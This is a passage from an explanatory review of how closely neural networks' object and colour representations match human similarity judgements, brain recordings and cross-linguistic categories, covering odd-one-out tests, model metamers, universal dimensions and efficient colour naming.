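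More capable models did not always match human similarity judgements better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models that score much lower on standard tests. FastText, a far smaller and older system that represents each word as a single fixed vector, also did notably well. The study doesn't cover the stronger models released since GPT-5.4, but it gives little reason to expect models to move steadily closer to human judgements as they become more capable.

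Studdiford and colleagues found that models agreed with people more on furniture and containers than on animals and food. This does not necessarily contradict the results for vision networks, because the two studies measured different things. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether a network pairs two animals when people do so because both are animals, while Studdiford and colleagues compared how models and people arrange the animals relative to one another. A model could separate animals from everything else and still disagree with people about which animals are most alike.

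Recent tests also show incomplete agreement between models and people. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), newer general-purpose vision networks generally agreed less with human judgements of broad similarity, including those from THINGS, than with judgements of fine visual similarity. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), models that represent both images and text agreed with people on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images, 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons between an image and a text, and fewer still between texts. These percentages come from different items and a different task, so they can't be placed on the THINGS scale of 33% to 67%.

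### Same choices, different grounds

A score measures how often a network and a person make the same choice, but not whether they make it for the same reason. Someone shown a lemon, a banana and a dog might group the lemon and banana because both are fruit, while a network might do so because both are yellow. Given a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, the person would group the strawberry with the banana, but the network would group it with the fire engine because both are red. If the test contains few triplets like the second one, the network can score highly even though it ignores whether things are fruit.

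In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) developed a way to identify the properties underlying similarity judgements. They fitted the same kind of model to the 4.7 million human choices and to 20 million choices calculated from VGG-16, a vision network trained on ImageNet. The model described each object by a short list of non-negative numbers, most of them near zero, so that each number could stand for a property such as being food or being round. The model needed 68 of these dimensions for the human choices and 70 for the network's.

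Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether the images that scored highest on each dimension shared a meaning, a visual appearance or a mixture of both. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated for people, while visual and mixed ones dominated for VGG-16. Visual and mixed dimensions also dominated for four other networks, including CLIP, although CLIP's visual bias was smaller. A check that used only the objects' names, not the raters' judgements, gave a similar pattern.

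Even dimensions that seemed to match often differed in detail. The best-matched pairs had a correlation of up to 0.80. But in one pair, the human dimension had consistently high values for animals, while the network's had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh, presumably because many photographs of animals in the training data included a cage. An observer who saw only the images with the highest values on the network's dimension would probably have called it an animal dimension.

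To find which dimensions mattered most to each choice, Mahner and colleagues removed them one at a time and recorded which removal most changed the predicted answer. Over 10 million triplets, people's choices depended mainly on semantic dimensions and the network's mainly on visual and mixed ones. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same object for different reasons. These differences could not be inferred from the overall correlation between the two similarity tables, which was 0.55.

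The contrast might come from the task, since people who see three unrelated objects may rely on what they know about them. Mahner and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by telling some people to attend to the object and others to the whole image, and found no detectable difference in their choices. Asking people to judge by looks alone would have been a stronger test. The network's result also depends on how strongly each property affects the distances in its representation. The linear adjustment in the 2022 study improved agreement without adding new information, so the networks must already have contained some properties that matter to people but had too little weight in the raw similarities.

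Language models seem to judge similarity on more human-like grounds, at least for objects with names. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and from multimodal models, which also take images. They fitted a 66-dimensional model to the choices over all 1,854 THINGS objects. The dimensions were interpretable, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people.

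*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) retrains multimodal models using an analysis that also finds 66 dimensions in human choices. The matching number is not itself evidence of agreement, because Mahner and colleagues got 68 from the same amount of human data with a different fitting method. The interpretable dimensions are better evidence. But "emerge naturally" can only mean that nobody programmed the dimensions in. These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly describe things as food, tools or animals. Du and colleagues show that such training is enough to produce human-like dimensions, but that doesn't make those dimensions natural for the data.

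Text seems to leave out other information that people use to judge similarity. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models recovered features that don't depend on the senses or on movement, but not those that do. VGG-16 had roughly the opposite weakness, with plenty of information about how things look and too little about what they are for.

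### Pictures with one animal's shape and another's skin

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually indicate the same category, because something with the shape of a cat also has the fur of a cat. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and networks on images in which the two conflict. The best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard vision network.

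ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet pictures would have seemed much more human-like on ordinary photographs. Its preference for texture over shape depended heavily on those training images. After training on versions with randomised textures, the network chose shape over texture about 81% of the time.

Later networks have relied more on shape, though unevenly. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape preference of 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision network. In the same year, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos turned Imagen, Google's image generator, into a classifier and measured 99%, slightly above people. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested multimodal models that answer questions about pictures. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's shape preference between 49% and 72%. The model must therefore have had access to both shape and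 texture, and its score partly measures which one the prompt encourages the model to use.

The meaning of the original result is also in dispute. Tom Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that a picture with conflicting cues forces a network to choose between them and doesn't measure how much it relies on each. They removed shape, texture and colour from images one at a time and found that standard networks trained on ImageNet relied mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a small part. This fits with Mahner and colleagues' finding that VGG-16 had dimensions for round, box-like and tube-like objects, so the networks do represent shape, though perhaps as local parts.

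A network might recognise the parts of an object without representing how they fit together. In a 2022 experiment that Muttenthaler and colleagues describe, Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner compared natural images with scrambled versions that kept much of the same texture. Networks could find the odd one out when it belonged to a different category. People can easily tell a natural image from its scrambled versions, but the networks' representations did not separate them.

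### Model metamers

Tests with conflicting cues can reveal only the differences that a researcher has thought to test. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather, Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues devised a method that doesn't require researchers to guess the differences in advance. In colour science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same to people. A model metamer is an image or sound that differs from a natural one but produces the same numbers in a chosen layer of a network.

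To make each new image, the researchers chose a natural image, recorded its representation in one layer of the network, and then started from random noise. They gradually adjusted the noise to bring its representation in that layer closer to the recorded one. They kept the result only if the match was close and the network gave both images the same label. Then they asked people to say what the new image showed.

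People often could not recognise metamers made from the late layers of many networks. A picture that a network treated as equivalent to a photograph of a dog might look like coloured static to a person. This happened with both self-supervised networks and those trained on human labels, and with sounds as well as images. Training networks to resist small changes designed to fool them made the metamers easier to recognise, but did not close the gap between people and networks.

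Similarity scores can't detect this difference. If a metamer replaced the original dog in a triplet, the network's similarities would barely change, because it represents the two almost identically, but people would choose very differently. The human category and the network's category can match on every photograph in a test yet differ outside it, like "green" and "grue".

Feather and colleagues also showed the metamers to other networks, which often failed to recognise them too. The metamers that other networks could recognise tended to be the ones that people could recognise. This suggests that each network ignores its own particular set of differences, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. These peculiarities probably do not reflect structure that is natural for the data, since other capable networks trained on similar data did not share them.

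Nobody will meet these images outside a laboratory, so they have little bearing on whether a network can sort photographs as people do. They matter more to whether the network has the same category, because a category also determines what doesn't belong. The test is also one-sided, because researchers can compute an image that matches a network's internal state but have no comparable way to construct one that matches a person's. They therefore can't check whether human vision has similar blind spots.

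### When a low score comes from the task

A network can score poorly even when it represents objects by the same properties as a person. In an invented example, a person and a network represent four rocks only by lightness and grain. One rock is dark and coarse, one dark and fine, one pale and coarse, and one pale and fine. The person gives lightness three times as much weight as grain, and the network does the reverse. In any set of three, the person therefore pairs the two rocks of the same shade, and the network pairs the two of the same grain. Their odd-one-out agreement is zero and their RSA score is only 0.5, although stretching one axis and squeezing the other would make the two spaces identical.

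Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, allowed for such differences in a study of 360 photographs of real rocks, 12 for each of 30 geological types. They asked several multimodal models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. For two older kinds of network, they calculated distances between representations instead. From each set of similarities they built an eight-dimensional space, then rotated and stretched it to match human ratings of lightness, grain size, shininess and other properties.

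The match was close on several properties. For GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for the contrast between red and green. That last correlation rose to 0.80 when GPT-4o's space had ten dimensions instead of eight, so the ratings contained information about colour that the eight-dimensional space had lost.

They also used each space to predict how trained participants had sorted 120 rocks into 10 types, including their mistakes. They assumed that people compare a new rock with the examples they remember.

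| Source of the space | Average correlation with human properties | Variation in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

Two of the models predicted people's sorting better than human similarity ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings are a less noisy version of human perception. The human ratings were certainly noisy, since most pairs of rocks had received only one or two. GPT-4o therefore outperformed a rough estimate of human similarity judgements, which doesn't show that it would outperform a more precise one. When the researchers added five more human-rated properties and let the properties have different weights, GPT-4o's lead shrank to 92.7% against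 92.1%.

The table also shows that matching people's properties doesn't guarantee matching their behaviour. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest average correlation but explained much less of the sorting than GPT-4o. Some of the gap between the multimodal models and the older networks, CLIP and ResNet-50, may come from how the researchers tested them rather than from what they had learned. The multimodal models received both rocks at once, with a request to compare how they looked, while the older networks processed each rock alone.

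There may be no single correct answer for a network to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Goodman's 1972 argument that similarity has no single definition because things can be alike in many ways. It also cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's finding that people's judgements depend on context and even on the order of comparison. In a triplet, the third object provides context. A whale and a cow go together as mammals when the third object is a shark, but if it is a sheep, the cow is much closer to the sheep than to the whale. A network with fixed similarities can reproduce both choices, but unlike people, it can't change how much weight it gives a property when the context changes.

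Similarity scores can also mislead by staying high when the relevant content is gone. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similar the internal representations of images and text were in 13 multimodal models. Replacing the image content with noise cut the models' accuracy on tasks by 38 to 50 percentage points but left the similarity scores nearly unchanged. Those scores compared representations within a model rather than models with people, but the same control would be useful in human comparisons.

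### Categories of words and their best examples

Odd-one-out scores give little information about category boundaries. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested these boundaries directly in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised results from three classic psychology studies, two by Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item was. They then took representations of the words from more than 40 language models and grouped them with k-means into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between the clusters and the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

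Every model did better than chance. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the fixed word representations at a model's input and about 0.55 for its best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods based on which words occur near each other, came close to modern models. Broad human categories are evidently easy to recover from human text. The test was unsupervised, but the text was written by people who already used the categories.

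The models did less well on the internal structure of categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the representation of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the representation of "penguin" was. The rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlation was even lower in the layers that separated the categories best. The models may still have information about typicality, since a model might answer correctly when asked which bird is more typical even if the distance between two word representations doesn't reflect the answer.

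Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They give each way of grouping n items a cost, with n_c the number of items in group c:

cost = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + average squared distance of items from the centre of their group

The part in brackets is the number of bits of information that knowing an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight words, it is 1 bit with two groups of four and 2 bits with four groups of two. Smaller groups need more bits but have less spread. The k-means groups always had a lower, and so better, score than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend towards statistical efficiency, while people keep a richer structure that helps with flexible reasoning.

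The comparison favours the models, though, because the formula uses distances between representations, and k-means groups items to minimise those same squared distances. People did not form their categories to be compact in a language model's space, so their categories were likely to score worse whatever their merits. The result shows that the human groups are not the most compact ones available in that space, but not that people are inefficient by their own standards.

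In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky treat efficient compression as common to people and models. They had language models repeatedly learn and pass on artificial systems of colour names, starting from random ones. The systems became more efficient over time, as they do with people. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal systems found among humans, while other models settled on simple ones. Research of this kind measures efficiency against how people perceive colour, and by that standard human colour names are close to optimal.

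## Comparisons with brain recordings

A person and a network can choose the same odd one out for different reasons. Brain recordings help here because they show some of what happens between seeing a picture and making a choice. They also let researchers test whether people also share the structure that networks have in common.

### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, as a rough sign of activity. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields and measures timing more precisely than fMRI but location less precisely. In monkeys, researchers can also record from small groups of cells with electrodes. The network receives the same pictures as the person or animal. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large fMRI collection,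 eight people only had to say whether they had seen each photograph before. They were not asked to compare or categorise anything.

RSA works here as it does with human judgements, except that the similarities come from the brain's responses to the pictures.

Regression is more common. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 recent fMRI studies of language models, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found that 22 used it. Let X be a table with a row for each picture and a column for each number in the network's representation, and let Y have the same rows and a column for each voxel. The researchers look for the table of weights W that minimises

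‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to pictures left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, often divided by the noise ceiling.

Researchers need to test the regression on pictures left out of the fitting, because a regression with many features can fit almost anything. With 1,000 pictures and 900 features of pure noise, ordinary regression would explain about 90% of the variation in brain responses to the pictures used for fitting, and none of the variation in responses to new ones.

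Even when tested on new pictures, regression can make a network look more brain-like than it is, because it can give a large weight to something the network barely represents. For example, a voxel might respond only to animals, while a network represents each photograph by two numbers. The first is 10 outdoors and −10 indoors, and the second is 0.1 for animals and −0.1 for everything else. If the photographs show an animal and a chair, each indoors and outdoors, the distances between the network's representations depend almost entirely on the setting, and its RSA score against the voxel is exactly zero. But regression with a small penalty can give the first number no weight and the second a large one, and so predict the voxel almost perfectly. A high regression score therefore shows that a network has the information, but doesn't show that it groups things by it.

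A network with more features gives the regression more predictors to fit the brain data with. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which the apparent advantage of larger language models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same width. Scores also depend on how much brain data is used to fit the regression. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found that increasing this amount raised scores more than either larger-scale training or further training on brain data did.

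### Dimensions that recur across networks

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored individual dimensions of networks instead of whole networks. They ran 72,128 photographs through each network and treated each principal component of each layer as one dimension. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the photographs vary along them.

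They then used 872 other photographs, which all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had viewed. For each dimension, they used regression to predict its values from the activity of another network, and correlated the predictions with the true values on left-out photographs. They repeated this with every other network in the set, and then with each person's visual cortex in place of a network:

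universality = median of the correlations across the other networks

brain similarity = mean of the correlations across the eight people

This regression predicts the network from the brain, which reverses the usual direction. A network can't raise its score by having many features, because the regression predicts each dimension separately. The results were very similar when Chen and Bonner replaced the regression with the single best-matching feature or voxel.

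They did this for four sets of networks. The table gives the rank correlation between universality and brain similarity in each set, before and after they controlled for the order of the components.

| Set of networks | Dimensions | Correlation | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
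| 9 with different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so they were peculiar to one network and absent from the brain recordings. A small minority scored high on both, so they were common among networks and resembled the brain. Hardly any resembled the brain but were rare among networks, although we would expect such dimensions if brain-like features required a particular architecture or task.

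The control matters because the largest components are the most likely to recur in other networks. It reduced the correlations a good deal but did not remove them. Learning still appears to matter, despite the high correlation for untrained networks. In trained networks, brain similarity rose sharply among the most widely shared dimensions, while in untrained networks even those dimensions had fairly low brain similarity. The rank correlation does not reflect this difference because it doesn't measure how steep a relationship is.

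The shared dimensions captured more than simple visual features. In the second-to-last layer of the nine networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped the photographs into clusters such as people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between photographs based on these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between the photographs' captions. The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks. Several of the nine tasks, such as working out how far a picture had been rotated, used no labels, so human labels can't fully explain the shared dimensions. But all nine networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so human choices still shaped their training data.

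Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions. The RSA scores against visual cortex hardly changed, and for trained networks they rose slightly. Chen and Bonner conclude that a small shared core accounts for most of the similarity between networks and visual cortex.

This conclusion may depend heavily on the use of RSA, which is sensitive mainly to the largest directions of variation in the network and the brain. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that responses to natural scenes spread over thousands of dimensions, most of which account for little of the variation. After aligning the responses of different people, they found that people share these small dimensions too, and argued that methods focused on the most prominent dimensions miss most of the information about the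 picture. A network could therefore match people on the ten largest dimensions and still lack most of what people's responses have in common.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended the comparison to 162 vision networks and the THINGS photographs. They summarised each network's similarity structure with 50 non-negative dimensions and asked people what the photographs that scored highest on a dimension had in common. People could identify no theme in 78% of the dimensions least shared across networks, while 80% of the most widely shared had a semantic theme, sometimes mixed with a visual one. This fits with the earlier finding that visual and mixed dimensions dominate in individual networks, because the dimensions peculiar to one network contributed as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones did.

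Networks with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. The correlation was 0.74. Macaques have no words for food or furniture, so the match can't come only from the way people name things. The correlation with accuracy in predicting human odd-one-out choices was similar, at 0.76, but the accuracy was modest. Predictions from the more widely shared half of each network's dimensions matched 42% of human choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

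### Choosing stimuli by how much networks agree

If brains and good networks have converged on the same representations, networks should match the brain best on the stimuli where they also match one another. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, by Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), tested this prediction with sentences and pictures. The researchers developed a way to find stimuli that different networks represent alike and stimuli that they represent differently. In both language and vision, networks matched the brain better on the stimuli they represented alike. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations.

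Selecting the stimuli in advance makes this a stronger test than another correlation over whatever pictures were available. But the conclusion holds only if brain responses are equally reliable for both sets of stimuli. If people's brains respond less consistently to the stimuli that networks disagree on, those stimuli would get lower scores even without any convergence.

*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports a contrary result. It scored each picture by how consistently a group of networks represented it, and separately by how consistently human visual cortex did in fMRI recordings. The two sets of scores showed little correlation, even for the later visual areas, whose function is closest to what the networks were trained to do. The fMRI data were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. The two studies also measured different things.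 Networks may match brains better on pictures where the networks agree, even if brains agree most with one another on other pictures.

### Size, training and accuracy

If networks approach the human representation as they improve, their brain scores should keep rising. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* by training versions of the self-supervised network DINOv3 from scratch. In their main network, the average correlation with fMRI responses rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterward, when the best voxel reached about 0.45. Scores for early visual areas rose first, while those for prefrontal areas needed much more training to rise. Larger networks scored only slightly higher, with the average rising from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion.

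Raugel and colleagues also trained three identical networks on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs, including Instagram posts and street views, one on satellite images, and one on microscope images of cells. Training raised the brain scores of all three, but ordinary photographs gave the highest scores in most regions, including the first visual area of the cortex. Raugel and colleagues describe the other two networks as converging partially, in early visual areas. This shows that the match with the brain depends on training with images roughly like what people see. It doesn't show that "dog" is an unnatural category for the data, because a network can't learn what dogs look like from satellite images.

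*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys and found that networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the cells' responses less well. This experiment alone would be weak evidence, because each monkey had viewed only 14 pictures and the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces. But *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) also found a decline in a standard set of monkey recordings. The best prediction scores rose until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variation in the responses, and then fell.

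Linsley and his co-authors think the more accurate networks use different features from those primates use. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise the object. In more accurate networks, the parts that most affected decisions matched the marked parts less well, and often included backgrounds or watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' cells better. The mismatch therefore probably comes more from the features that networks learn than from their architecture.

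In these comparisons, the networks differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and fitted curves to the results. With C as the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 as the best possible score, the curves were:

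match with monkey brain recordings = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

match with the mistakes people make = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

The first curve levels off at 0.48. The second approaches 1, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation, so the prediction of a near-perfect match is a long extrapolation. Still, the two curves show that a network can come to make more human-like mistakes while its internal processing gets no closer to the brain's, which behavioural data alone would not reveal.

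The 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues found the same levelling-off in eight collections of recordings from people and monkeys. The small gains from size in Raugel and colleagues' networks are consistent with this. The decline that Linsley's group found may come from the methods engineers have used to raise ImageNet accuracy, rather than from accuracy itself. None of this evidence supports the idea that networks steadily approach the human representation. Language models may also level off early, since López-Cardona and colleagues report that models trained on 100 million words matched brain responses about as well as models trained on billions.

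### Shared edges and shared categories

Convergence is best established in early vision, where people, mice and many networks all have detectors for edges at particular angles. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation that such detectors are the best way to encode natural images with limited energy. Edges are therefore a good candidate for being natural for the data.

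But this isn't evidence about categories. An edge detector responds to a change from light to dark in a small part of the image, and the outlines of whales, sharks and cows all contain such changes. The same detectors could supply the input for the category "dog" or for "dog or teapot". A network could also get much of its brain score from matching early visual areas, so a high average over the whole visual cortex is weak evidence about categories. Chen and Bonner's results are more relevant because they show shared, brain-like dimensions in late layers too.

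Bosch and colleagues doubt that even those dimensions show convergence on a single best representation. They use the biological term "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on (bees, for example, see ultraviolet but not red). They argue that systems share representations to the extent that their senses, goals and resources overlap, and that the remaining differences can be useful adaptations rather than errors.

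Bees and people receive different observations, so the bee is not a counterexample to categories that are natural for the data. A better test keeps the observations the same and changes the goal. Mahner and colleagues' 2026 study included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. These networks had few widely shared dimensions. The average universality score for each type of task was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures scored lowest. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but this comparison suggests that the task matters a good deal. They acknowledge that their full collection leans towards tasks that people find useful.

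## Colour, living things and artefacts: how far people themselves agree

Comparisons of networks with people mostly treat people as a single standard. A noise ceiling accounts for disagreement among the participants in one study, but not for differences between them and people elsewhere. Where people categorise things differently, no network can match everyone, so "human-like" has a clear meaning only where people agree. Studies of how people categorise animals, containers and colours suggest that they agree to different degrees in different domains, and for different reasons.

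### Animals

Anthropologists such as Brent Berlin have documented both recurring patterns and variation in how languages classify animals. In 1984, Cecil Brown compared 144 languages and proposed that they acquire broad animal terms in a rough order. Some languages have no such terms. In his account, words for fish, bird and snake come first, in no fixed order, followed by words for mammals and "wugs", his term for worms, bugs and other small creatures. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) report in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* that critics found the data insufficiently accurate, and they treat Brown's order as a rough approximation.

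Fish, birds and snakes have very different bodies, so it makes sense that many languages name them separately. But the categories people agree on do not always match biological ones. Mammals share a common ancestor that is not also the ancestor of birds or fish, yet languages tend to add a word for them late. Worms and insects, grouped together as "wugs", belong to distant branches of the animal kingdom and are alike mainly in being small compared with a person. People also differ in how finely they divide living things, since experts use specific categories as readily as basic ones.

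### Containers

People make artefacts to suit their needs, so there is less reason to expect the same categories everywhere. Zaslavsky and colleagues' 2019 study used names that 32 Dutch speakers and 30 French speakers had given to pictures of 192 household containers. The two sets of names were fairly similar. Dutch *fles* roughly matches French *bouteille*, for instance, although French distinguishes a *bouteille* from a *flacon* and Dutch does not. Speakers of the same language also disagreed, and for some containers no more than 40% of them chose the same name.

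Earlier research had found that speakers of different languages differ only slightly in how similar they judge containers to be. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore used Dutch speakers' similarity judgements to analyse both Dutch and French. If that finding is right, people can agree on how similar containers are and still divide them into different named categories. A network could then reproduce human similarity judgements perfectly without representing the boundary between a *bouteille* and a *flacon*. Dutch and French are related languages, though, so this comparison probably understates how much container names vary.

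### Colour names in 110 languages

Colour has the best cross-cultural data. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that all languages draw their basic colour words from the same eleven categories. Their evidence was weak, because they had tested only 20 languages, mostly with one speaker each, and all the speakers also knew English. To address these problems, researchers for the World Color Survey visited speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 per language, and asked them to name 330 coloured chips.

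Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, tested whether colour words from different languages cluster together more than chance would predict. They represented each word by the average position of the colour chips it named, measured in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. They then rotated each language's words around the hue circle by a random amount, which preserves the spacing of the words within a language but destroys any match between languages. The real words clustered more tightly across languages than those in any of 1,000 randomised versions. The clusters also tended to lie near the centres of the English basic colour words.

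But languages can share the centres of colour categories and still draw different boundaries. Most of the survey's languages use one word for both green and blue, and almost none has a word for pink or orange. Kay and Regier describe experiments with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea whose colour boundaries differ from those of English. When relying on memory, Berinmo speakers were better at telling colours apart if the colours fell on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, and English speakers showed the same advantage at English boundaries. So a shared similarity structure may depend partly on language, at least when a task involves memory.

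Even a single community may not share one system of colour names. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colours unnamed and agreed little about the names of most others. When the researchers analysed how individual speakers used their words, they found the colour categories common in other languages only in an early form.

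### A trade-off between simplicity and accuracy

Terry Regier and others have argued that colour words vary within limits because every language has to balance simplicity against accuracy. A single colour word would be simple but couldn't distinguish one colour from another, while a word for every shade would be accurate but hard to learn and use. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) makes this trade-off precise by modelling a speaker who has a colour in mind and a listener who hears only a word for it.

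Suppose that people need to talk about red, orange, green and blue equally often. Perception is imprecise, so a speaker who means one of these colours thinks of that colour with probability 0.8 and of the most similar one with probability 0.2. Red and orange are most similar to each other, as are green and blue. Complexity is the information a word carries about which colour the speaker means. Accuracy is the information it gives the listener about which colour the speaker is thinking of.

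| Words | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Red-or-orange, green-or-blue | 1 | 1 |
| Red-or-green, orange-or-blue | 1 | 0.28 |
| One word for each colour | 2 | 1.28 |

The second and third systems are equally complex, but the second is much more accurate because each of its words covers colours that look alike. Giving each colour its own word adds one bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy.

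An efficient system makes this quantity as small as possible:

complexity − β · accuracy

The number β sets how much weight accuracy gets. If β is less than 1, a single word is best. Among the four systems in the table, the one with a word for red or orange and a word for green or blue is best when β is between 1 and about 3.6, and above that four words are best. For example, all four-colour communities with a β of 1.1 would do well to have one word for green and blue.

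With real colours, the calculation gives the highest accuracy a naming system can reach at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the survey's languages and American English all lie near this limit. Their average inefficiency was 0.18, where 0 is perfect, and changing β alone produced artificial systems that resembled many of the real ones. They estimated how often people need each colour from the same naming data, but the result also held for languages they had left out of the estimate.

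The 2019 study found that Dutch and French container names are also close to the efficiency limit and more efficient than any of 10,000 scrambled versions of each. For animals, efficient groupings arranged by increasing complexity reproduced parts of Brown's order.

### Efficient systems that no language uses

Efficiency does not determine which colour categories a language will have. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems. For each system, they placed between three and ten words at random in CIELAB space and made each word most likely to be used for the colours nearest to it. All the systems were highly efficient, but 38% were clearly unlike any language in the survey. Even these dissimilar systems tended to be more efficient than the human ones.

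This suggests that much of the efficiency result comes from a fairly weak property, that people use one word for colours that look alike to them. An earlier version of the efficiency argument also worked less well for larger vocabularies. In 2007, Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that languages divide colour space so that colours with the same name are as similar as possible and colours with different names as different as possible. They considered systems of up to six categories. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, found that the criterion gave mixed results for seven to ten categories and unsatisfactory results for eleven, the number in most industrialised societies.

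Carlsson and colleagues came closer to human systems by having networks pass their colour words on to new networks. One small network named colours and another guessed which colour it meant, and both improved with practice. The naming network then produced 300 examples, a new network learned from them, and the process repeated. The final systems were about as efficient as the random systems but more like human languages. Neither the guessing game nor passing on the words worked as well alone. If human colour words developed in a similar way, their boundaries depend partly on what people can learn from a limited number of examples.

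### The world, the senses and local use

One way to find out what fixes a category is to ask what would have to change for it to change. The world fixes most of the structure that separates birds from fish, since they differ in their skeletons, skin, breathing and reproduction, and observers with quite different senses could still tell them apart.

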